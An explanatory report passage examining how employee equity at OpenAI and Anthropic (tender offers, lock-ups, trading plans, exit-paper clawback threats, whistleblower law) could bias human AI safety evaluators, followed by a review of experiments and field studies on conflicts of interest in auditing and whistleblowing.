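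OpenAI also had broad discretion over individual sellers. Former staff could take part only if they complied with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", and the company warned in its exit papers that anybody who refused to sign a release would miss future sales. One former employee wrote to ask whether OpenAI would ever exclude people from a tender, and under what circumstances, but had not received a reply when CNBC spoke to him. The company told CNBC that it had offered all eligible current and former employees a chance to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed. There is no public evidence that it ever excluded a critic, but the wording allowed it to, so an employee deciding whether to object to a model release would have had to consider the possibility.

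Later that month, OpenAI gave current and former staff the same sales limit and let people who worked for competitors take part (CNBC, *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*, 2024). It also promised not to enforce a term that let it buy out former employees at market value whenever it chose. Current staff still had priority when sellers offered more stock than investors wanted, so the SoftBank sale guaranteed former employees only $2 million each. Leaving could still delay a payout, but the length of the delay now depended on how many people wanted to sell.

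### The sales of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's next tender offer, in October 2025, was far larger. Current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion, which made OpenAI the world's most valuable startup (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*). In August, Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank had separately bought $1 billion of employees' shares at a valuation of $300 billion.

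OpenAI raised the limit per seller from $10 million to $30 million for the October sale, at the investors' request. About 75 people sold the full $30 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Together they sold about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The more than 600 sellers averaged at most $11 million each. A higher limit increases how much a seller can gain by holding back an adverse finding until the sale closes. Under the assumptions of the worked example, someone with $30 million to sell would gain about $6.4 million this way.

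By February 2026, Anthropic was planning its own tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation*, 2026). Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T*, puts the sale at $6 billion and writes that many employees declined to take part. Within days of the sale closing, Anthropic disclosed that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The company listed in November at more than four times the tender valuation, so employees who kept their shares did well.

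Their choice is a problem for the worked example, which assumes that the evaluator would accept a discount to get cash. A colleague who thinks the shares are worth twice the tender price loses nothing if the sale falls through. The pressure before a closing date is probably strongest on employees who need the money or doubt that the price will keep rising. Discovering a serious fault in the company's main product gives an employee a new reason for that doubt.

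### Lock-ups after a stock-market listing

Once a company lists its shares, employees no longer need it to arrange a sale, but most of them have to wait for a lock-up to end. A lock-up is an agreement with the banks running the offering not to sell for a set period. The law firm Cooley's model prospectus contains the standard version, in which directors, executives and the holders of nearly all the stock agree not to sell for 180 days without written consent.

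Anthropic's terms are more complicated. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days from the 18 November 2026 prospectus, or until mid-May 2027. It could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. The co-founders must wait up to 365 days, or until after the third-quarter results, although some of their shares may become available at around 180 days.

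However, employees, former employees, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers could together sell up to 10% of their locked-up holdings from the first day of trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the maximum at 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offering price. About 1.3 billion other restricted shares become eligible for sale on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion on the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its annual results.

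Bad news affects employees' finances differently once a company is listed. At a private company, the price in a tender offer is fixed in advance, so a minor breach may not affect it, but a serious one can get the year's only sale cancelled. At a listed company, investors can react to a minor breach within minutes. An employee whose shares are free to trade can still sell after bad news, but at a lower price. She therefore has less reason to worry about one date and more reason to care about every finding that will be made public.

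During a lock-up, the timing of a safety finding again affects how much an evaluator stands to lose. Suppose the evaluator sold 10% of her stock on the first day and plans to sell the remaining $2.7 million in mid-May. A finding in April that lowers the price by 10% would cost her $270,000, and the same finding in June would cost her nothing. Anthropic will probably publish at least one of its regular Risk Reports before the lock-up ends.

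Insider-trading law deals with part of this problem. An employee may not sell shares on the basis of important information that the public does not have, so the evaluator cannot lawfully finish her report in April, keep it quiet and sell in May. But she can sell in May if she has not yet run the test, so the law may give her a reason to delay testing.

A long lock-up can also encourage caution, because it stops owners from selling before a hidden fault comes to light. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan cannot sell most of their shares for many months, and Anthropic paused new advanced releases while both were locked up. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported before the listing that the company had considered longer lock-ups than usual, together with a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the offering itself. The founders'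 final terms combined a lock-up with some selling in the offering, but a lock-up of at most a year does little to encourage caution about a disaster that takes three years to develop.

### Pre-set trading plans

In July 2026, Anthropic was considering whether to make its ordinary employees sell stock only through pre-set trading plans, as first reported in The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* (2026). Under such a plan, an employee specifies in advance how many shares to sell, when and at what price, and the sales happen automatically. These are usually called 10b5-1 plans, after the US Securities and Exchange Commission rule that gives people who use them a defence against charges of insider trading. To have this defence, they must adopt the plan before they learn anything important that the public does not know. Since 2022, the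 rule has also required them to wait before the first sale, for at least 90 days for directors and officers and 30 days for other employees.

According to 茄子 (2026), in *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票*, a Chinese-language account, Anthropic was considering trading plans because it wanted staff to keep sharing information freely after the listing, and people who know a lot about unreleased models can easily face accusations of insider trading. The plans would also have spread employees' sales over a longer period. Anthropic had not yet decided whether to adopt them. Doing so would have been unusual, since the law firm Gibson Dunn found that only 13% of S&P 100 companies required or encouraged even their directors and top executives to trade solely through such plans. Liz Walsh, a capital markets lawyer at Mayer Brown, said that more companies with a lot of confidential technology were considering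 them for all staff.

Under the plans, a safety evaluator who discovers a dangerous capability could not rush to sell her shares before the public hears about it, because she would have set the dates and amounts of her sales months earlier. The company could show her sensitive results without having to forbid her to sell.

But she knows the sale dates and could still influence when the bad news arrives. Suppose her plan sells $100,000 of stock on the first of each month, and on 25 March she finishes a test whose result will lower the price by 10%. If she submits it at once, the April sale brings in $90,000. If she submits it on 2 April, the sale brings in $100,000. Waiting the extra week gains her $10,000, less than a tenth of what she could gain by waiting for the tender offer to close, so many small sales are clearly better than one large one.

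Many plans set a minimum price so that shares aren't sold cheaply. If hers allowed sales only above $80 and the stock stood at $83, a 10% fall would take the price to $74.70 and block the April sale. She would then be back in much the same position as an employee waiting for a tender offer that bad news could cancel. A plan for someone who makes safety findings would therefore be better without a minimum price.

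Rule 10b5-1 also requires people to act in good faith towards their trading plans, and delaying a finding to protect a scheduled sale would probably break that condition. Proving this would be difficult if the delay was an extra week of testing. It would be even harder with a chief executive or a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who can influence when a whole risk assessment is finished, not just one test.

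A trading plan also does little to reduce a large holding quickly. A founder who sold 1% of his original stake every month would still own 88% of it after a year, and any adverse finding he approved during that year would lower the value of his remaining shares.

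## OpenAI's exit papers and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI's staff could not count on keeping equity they had already earned. This gave evaluators a financial worry beyond the share price or the closing date of a tender offer. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and told them they could lose their vested equity if they refused. A contract term that lets a company take back earned equity is called a vested-equity clawback. Banks can also take back pay after misconduct or a false report, but OpenAI's terms applied to people who had done nothing wrong.

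### What leavers had to sign

In mid-May 2024, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned along with Jan Leike, who had led the company's research on controlling very advanced AI with him. Leike at first announced only "I resigned", and other former employees offered no explanation. On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported a reason for the silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who declined to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

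Five days later, Vox published a second report by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. A holding company handled employees' equity, and its incorporation papers required departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and many employers ask for one, but OpenAI's version also contained the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. An employee who read her contract carefully when she joined might have learned that she would have to sign a release when she left, but not that it would restrict what she could say about the company.

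A departing employee also received nothing new from OpenAI for signing, only equity she already owned. A contract normally requires each side to give something, so a court might have refused to enforce her promise, but she would have had to risk the equity to find out.

Some departing employees had much less than 60 days to sign. In two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to get legal advice, an OpenAI representative insisted on the original deadline. Another employee, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

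The holding company's papers also gave OpenAI "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce any dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. One former employee rejected the first set of exit papers and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his units and threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than people). He refused to sign the exit papers and expected to forfeit his equity. In June he told the *New York Times* that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

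Kokotajlo could publicly confirm what he believed he had given up because he had not signed the agreement, whereas people who had signed could not even acknowledge that it existed.

Most departing employees signed. Some presumably had no complaint, and others may have missed the clause or taken it for routine paperwork, so the signatures don't prove that OpenAI bought the silence of people with something serious to report. The threat probably had the most effect on people with moderate concerns. Few people would give up $2 million in vested units to publish an article saying that the company's testing is somewhat careless, especially if the article might change very little. Somebody who expects the company to cause a catastrophe might well do so. The public would then hear mainly from the most alarmed former employees, and could easily dismiss them as unrepresentative.

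### What the executives knew

After Piper's first report, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. A day later, Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote that OpenAI had never used it and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

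The executives' signatures are hard to reconcile with these accounts. Altman signed the holding company's incorporation papers on 10 April 2023. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice-president in charge of personnel, signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the agreement with the non-disparagement clause. OpenAI was still using these terms in exit papers on 29 April 2024, around or after the time Kwon's team noticed the problem.

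Altman had the chance to read the incorporation papers he signed, but he could have missed a few clauses, since chief executives sign long legal documents drafted by their lawyers. This is less plausible for Kwon, because the condition was hard to miss in the letter he signed. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge and did not get a direct answer.

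Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later wrote in a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, so he was not a neutral witness, although a false declaration would have carried legal risks for him.

No published evidence contradicts Altman's other claim, that OpenAI never took back vested equity. But the threat may still have worked, because a company has no reason to carry out such a threat against employees who sign.

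On 22 May, OpenAI promised never to take away vested equity and to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from their existing non-disparagement promises, unless the promise was mutual, and then wrote to tell them. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to Piper before the release later confirmed to her that OpenAI had released them, and she knew of nobody with an ordinary agreement whom it had refused.

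### Effects on people still in their jobs

The exit agreement restricted what people could say after they left, and a safety decision-maker makes her findings before then. But if she knew the terms, she had reasons to keep criticism off the record while she was still employed.

In early 2024, OpenAI had the power to cancel the equity of anyone it dismissed. Suppose the evaluator with $3 million in equity, half of it vested, had worked there then. If an adverse finding raised her chance of being dismissed and losing her vested units by two percentage points, it would cost her an expected $30,000 (2% of $1.5 million), as much as she already stood to lose through the share price.

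A critical memo could also cause her trouble after she left. If a journalist obtained it a year later, OpenAI might suspect her of leaking it, and the company would still control whether she could sell her equity. She could avoid this risk by raising her concern in conversation instead, but then the directors might never hear of it, and an outside reviewer could not later establish whether anyone had warned the company.

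The terms also weakened her bargaining position. Executives have more reason to take a finding seriously if its author might resign and publicly explain why. If they expect her to sign away that right to protect $1.5 million, they have less to fear from her resignation. This would be true even if she was not frightened, as long as they assumed she would sign.

The exit terms could deter only employees who knew about them, and the secrecy clause stopped leavers from warning the colleagues who stayed. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside OpenAI after the first report, which suggests many employees were learning about the terms for the first time. Before May 2024, the threat probably affected a fairly small group of staff who had seen the papers or heard about them privately. After that month, staff knew about the terms, but OpenAI had withdrawn them.

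OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, so the framework and the old exit terms overlapped for about five months. No published case shows that anyone changed, delayed or withheld a compliance finding because of the clause.

The closest candidate is the testing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Senator Charles Grassley (2024), in a letter to Altman, cited a *Washington Post* report that safety staff had rushed the tests to meet the launch date. The report appeared in July, some weeks after OpenAI dropped the exit terms. This timing is consistent with the threat having kept people quiet, but a newspaper could easily need two months to investigate the tests, and the launch date explains why they were hurried without any threat to equity.

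Former employees also differ in how much they think about their equity. In July 2026, a former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up vested equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. He suspected that most of his former colleagues did not dwell on theirs. Ho did not link his worry to retaliation, and he may have been worried only about the share price. But an employee who resigns can remain financially dependent on the company for years.

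### The complaint to the securities regulator

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter calling on AI companies to protect people who warn about risks. Among other things, they asked the companies not to punish critics by interfering with their vested financial benefits. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, said the non-disclosure terms and a colleague's dismissal had led to the letter's demands, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024).

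Anonymous whistleblowers also filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and followed it with a letter to its chair on 1 July. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to federal financial awards for whistleblowers and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. A 2024 press release from the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*, presented the contracts as an obstacle to reporting AI safety concerns.

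Such a complaint can go to the SEC because the agency forbids companies to hinder people from reporting possible securities violations to it, and it can punish a company for a contract's wording alone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form, although it knew of no employee the form had stopped from reporting. So the SEC already treats a threat as harmful even if it is never carried out, at least when the threat might keep information from the SEC itself.

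The rule has an important gap for AI safety. An employee who reports that her company misled investors about a model's safeguards is probably describing a securities violation, but if the company has accurately described a dangerous model to investors, there may be no violation to report.

The SEC would not tell Business Insider whether it had received a submission. Grassley asked OpenAI to provide its revised agreements, list staff requests since 2023 to speak to federal authorities, and disclose any SEC investigations. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known.

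### Anthropic's agreements

The OpenAI reports led people to ask what other labs made their staff sign. In the summer of 2024, Sam McCandlish, then Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), said the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had begun removing them on 1 June. He said the company had never tied the terms to vested equity, that people who had signed were free to say so, and that it would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

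McCandlish conceded that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal them. A former employee disputed this, saying his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. At least some of Anthropic's agreements therefore resembled OpenAI's in their secrecy.

Both companies' terms could buy silence, but the financial stakes were very different. Severance is extra pay offered when somebody leaves, so an employee who refused Anthropic's terms gave up money she had not yet earned and was no poorer than before. For the evaluator on $400,000 a year, three months' severance would be $100,000. Under OpenAI's terms, she would have risked $1.5 million that was already hers.

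Anthropic has since committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any agreement it offers with a non-disparagement clause must leave the signer free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. This addresses the two features that made OpenAI's agreement so restrictive. The commitment also covers statements to the press, which most whistleblower laws do not.

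The commitment does not mention equity, and neither does the RSP's separate promise to protect people who report noncompliance from retaliation. Cancelling someone's stock because she criticised the company would surely violate the spirit of both, but she would have to rely on their general wording to argue that. Anthropic can also revise the policy.

Anthropic's more detailed anti-retaliation policy is narrow too. The AI Whistleblower Initiative points out that the policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. Outside research partners and evaluators can apparently use the policy's reporting channel, although Anthropic wrote it mainly for employees and directors.

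### California's law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these protections legal force. Its whistleblower section (FindLaw, 2026) bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting dangers, and from retaliating against them for doing so. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's own superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not statements to journalists. OpenAI's old agreement would now be unlawful where it blocked reports to officials, but a promise not to criticise the company in public could still be lawful.

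SB 53 protects reports to superiors, so an evaluator who tells her manager that the company has broken its published safety framework is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees can report violations of the law itself, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework.

Reports of dangers that break no law have weaker protection. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can claim it, and the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the evaluator concludes that a model has crossed a threshold for automating AI research, the company may have broken no rule, and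 she may be unable to connect the finding to a specific disaster of that size. The law might then not protect her report, even though the finding could cost the company a great deal of money.

If the company dismisses her after she makes a protected report, under SB 53 she need only show in court that the report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a judge to intervene before the trial, and the judge must consider how the company's conduct might discourage other employees from asserting their rights.

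SB 53 does not mention equity. A company that cancelled vested units because of a protected report would very probably be retaliating, and a court could order it to stop. But an employee might find it harder to prove that the company left her out of a share sale for the same reason. Her protection after she leaves is also less clear, since the law's whistleblower section refers to employees. That section does not protect contractors, who do some of the testing at AI labs. The California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill, which Anthropic supported.

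The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. That is less than 1% of the $1.5 million in vested equity the evaluator would have at risk, and trivial for a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A lawsuit for damages is a stronger deterrent, but the employee has to be willing to bring it.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. His office, in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cited restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill and said it would protect both current and former employees. Covering former employees would close part of the gap in California's law, since the people OpenAI threatened had already left or were leaving.

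The bill would let a worker take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss. If the company retaliated, she could win back her job and receive double her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). If the evaluator were out of work for a year, double her $400,000 salary would be $800,000, only about half of her vested equity. A court might have to decide whether lost pay included stock.

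As of June 2026, the Senate had taken no action on the bill since sending it to committee the day it was introduced. A tracker of selected federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one as enacted by August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

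### Which protections cover equity

OpenAI's May 2024 promise is the only measure here that explicitly protects vested equity. The others mainly protect speech or employment, and an employee would have to argue that they also cover her stock.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Speech | Employment | Vested equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to staff | Company promise, made in May 2024 | Public criticism by former staff, unless the agreement was mutual | Not covered | Expressly protected from cancellation |
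| Anthropic's RSP | Voluntary policy, in force | Public safety concerns; internal reports of noncompliance | General promise against retaliation | Not mentioned |
| SEC whistleblower rules | In force | Reports of possible securities violations | Protected for qualifying reports | Protected only if the threat impedes or punishes such a report |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports to authorities and inside the company | Protected for qualifying reports | Not mentioned; cancellation could count as retaliation |
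| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not enacted | Reports to federal authorities and inside the company | Reinstatement and double back pay | Would depend on how courts calculated the loss |

OpenAI's promise is broad, but its legal force is uncertain. The company made it in statements and letters after a scandal, and former staff gave nothing in return, so a court might not treat it as a contract. Someone who relied on the promise when she criticised the company could still argue that it is binding, and OpenAI would find it much harder to recruit if it broke the promise.

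A stock-market listing may protect vested equity better than any of these measures, because an Anthropic employee can sell her shares once her lock-up ends, whatever she has said about the company.

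## Experiments and field studies on whether pay bends judgment

An evaluator who can gain $127,500 by submitting a finding six weeks late has a motive to wait, but people often pass up money when taking it would mean distorting the truth. Researchers have studied when people give in to such motives, mostly among auditors, company directors, lawyers and pollution inspectors. On the whole, they find that a financial stake in the answer does bias judgment, though the evidence on stock is more mixed.

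A financial stake can bias an evaluator's judgment whether or not she intends it. She may know what the evidence shows and report something else, or she may read the evidence in a way that suits her and sincerely believe the result. The threat of punishment may deter deliberate misreporting, but it does little to prevent unintended bias, because the evaluator thinks she is already telling the truth. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this unintended bias "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them.

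### Biased judgments that people believe

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments on how people judge fairness when they have something to gain. In an early one, people decided what somebody should earn for ten hours' work if a colleague had received $25 for seven. Those who imagined having worked the seven hours chose $30.29 on average, and those who imagined having worked the ten chose $35.24. One can reasonably argue for equal hourly pay, which would come to $35.71, or for similar total pay because both people did the same job. Each group leaned towards the principle that favoured it.

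In other experiments, participants drew the role of plaintiff or defendant at random, read the same case file and tried to negotiate a settlement. The two sides formed different ideas of what was fair, and the wider the gap, the more often they failed to settle. Babcock and Loewenstein say the bias arises because people who know which side they are on give more weight to the facts that help it. They also describe a field study that found a similar bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

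Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company they were auditing had hired them, and half read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The auditors working for the company also gave more generous valuations of the disputed items, but that difference was not statistically significant.

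Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the client was imaginary and nobody's fee depended on the answer. The auditors also had reason to watch for bias, since their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

A second experiment tested the effect of money directly. The researchers put 112 people, with an average age of 24, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent to advise each of them on the price of a company. After giving their public advice, the agents wrote a private valuation that only the experimenters would see. A panel of accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned a $3 bonus if their private valuation came within $3 million of that figure. Agents gained nothing by favouring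 their clients in private and might lose the bonus, but sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, yet their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. People cannot correct for a bias when they don't know how large it is, even if they are paid to.

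The type of pay made no detectable difference to these private valuations, although Moore and colleagues had predicted that agents with more money at stake would be more biased. Some agents received a fixed $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some a small fee plus whatever their client later chose to give them. In a third experiment, every agent received the fixed $9, and the sellers' agents still valued the company about $5 million higher than the buyers' agents did.

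If that result holds outside the laboratory, removing an evaluator's stock would leave much of her bias, because she would still work for the company and answer to people who want the launch. But the experiment is weak evidence that money is harmless. It divided 56 agents among six combinations of role and pay, about nine in each, with only a few dollars at stake. The private valuations also rewarded only accuracy, so they do not measure what people report when a convenient answer pays better than a true one.

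### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has run a much larger test, with real compliance findings and penalties. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors charged an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had not taken.

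Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the findings.
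- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the unreformed plants, auditors reported 93% of readings for particulates (fine dust and soot) as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where only 19% of the repeat readings fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

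The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms working at both reformed and unreformed plants at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at the reformed ones. The same firms reported differently when the arrangement stopped rewarding leniency, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this figure, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

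Every reformed plant got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which part caused the effect. Flat pay from a central fund is the closest match to taking away an evaluator's stock, but Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would have achieved much alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could reward lenient ones with next year's contract, and without repeat measurements, auditors could take bribes on top of the flat fee.

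Some evidence exists on the separate parts of the reform, but none of it comes from random assignment. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Accuracy pay began at all those plants at once, so something else that happened then could have caused the jump. Late in the second year, the researchers extended their checks, which repeated the auditors' measurements, to unreformed plants. Audit firms that had recently had a client checked in that round reported more accurately at unreformed plants, but not at reformed ones, where checks had been routine for nearly two years. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the firms had realised a check was now possible at unreformed plants too.

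Even after the reform, auditors put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. Under both systems, about 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year. The auditors' financial interest also differed from an AI evaluator's, since they wanted to be hired again and owned no stock. A firm that reports readings it never took is doing so deliberately, so the Gujarat study is mainly evidence about deliberate misreporting and how to stop it, rather than about unintended bias.

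### Stock options and whistleblowing

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether stock options keep ordinary employees quiet. They studied 663 companies that shareholders had sued over misleading accounts, in 784 cases from 1996 to 2011, and measured how many options the companies granted to staff below the executive level. Posner (2016) summarises the figures, which are percentages of each company's total shares.

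| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary employees |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Accused companies with an employee whistleblower, during the misreporting | 1.37% |
| Accused companies without one, during the misreporting | 2.44% |

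Misreporting companies that avoided a whistleblower granted 78% more stock options during the misreporting than those that had one. Their employees also held options on more of the company's shares, 6.14% compared with 3.47%. Call and colleagues conclude that options discourage employees from blowing the whistle, and that managers may grant them partly for that reason. The first claim could be true without the second, because options granted only to recruit people would give them the same reason to keep quiet.

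Call and colleagues concede that their evidence is "circumstantial", because they could not observe why anybody spoke up or stayed silent. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agrees and finds the pattern puzzling in several respects. Other explanations are possible. A company with a fast-rising share price may hand out options freely, and its staff may be proud of it and slow to suspect fraud. Employees may also be unhappier at companies that grant few options.

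The financial motive is real. According to the University of Georgia, Bowen, Call and Rajgopal studied 81 companies that whistleblowers had accused in the press. In the five days around the reports, the companies' shares did 2.84% worse than other companies' shares, and 7.3% worse when the allegation was about manipulated earnings. Underperformance of that size would cost the evaluator with $3 million in stock about $85,000 and $219,000, respectively.

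Employees can also protect a share price without hiding anything. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies did more to flatter their earnings when they gave ordinary staff more options. They did this through real business decisions, such as the timing of spending, rather than through accounting estimates. The link was weaker where monitoring was more intense. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), a summary by the same researchers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that monitors look harder at the accounts when ordinary employees hold a lot of equity, which might explain why the effect appears in business decisions instead. Similarly, an evaluator could keep repeating a test until a tender offer has closed without putting anything false in her report.

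One experiment partly contradicts these findings. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 people what they would do if they discovered a fraud, and varied whether their stock options were about to vest and whether the options were worth anything. Valuable options made people more willing to report when the options would vest soon. The researchers suggest that these employees had something to lose and wanted to stop the damage. This supports the argument that equity can sometimes reward caution.

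But half of the participants who held stock options said they would sell their stock before reporting if they could, which would be illegal insider trading. Some of them may have been willing to report only if they could get their money out first. The experiment also measured intentions in an imagined case, and the paper was still under substantial revision. Scheetz and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman in which people with freely tradable stock were less willing to report than people with restricted stock. If that is right, a lock-up may make staff more willing to report.

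### Directors who oversee the accounts

A listed company's audit committee is a group of directors who oversee its accounts and its outside auditor. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a similar role in safety, since its members do not run the tests but can question the people who do. The usual thinking about stock ownership is inconsistent. Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009), in *Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?*, point out that an auditor who owns shares in a client violates independence standards, yet many people think audit committee members should own shares so that their interests match those of other shareholders.

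Magilke and colleagues tested whether pay biases judgment in an artificial market where participants played committee members. One group received only cash. A second received stock-like pay that rose with the wealth of current shareholders, who gain if a report flatters the company before they sell. A third group's pay rose with the wealth of future shareholders, who gain if they can buy cheaply. The cash group was the most objective. The other two biased their reports towards the shareholders their pay depended on, at the expense of the other shareholders. This is good evidence that the pay caused the bias, because the bias changed direction when the pay did. The study's weakness is its simplified market, in which nobody had a career or reputation at risk.

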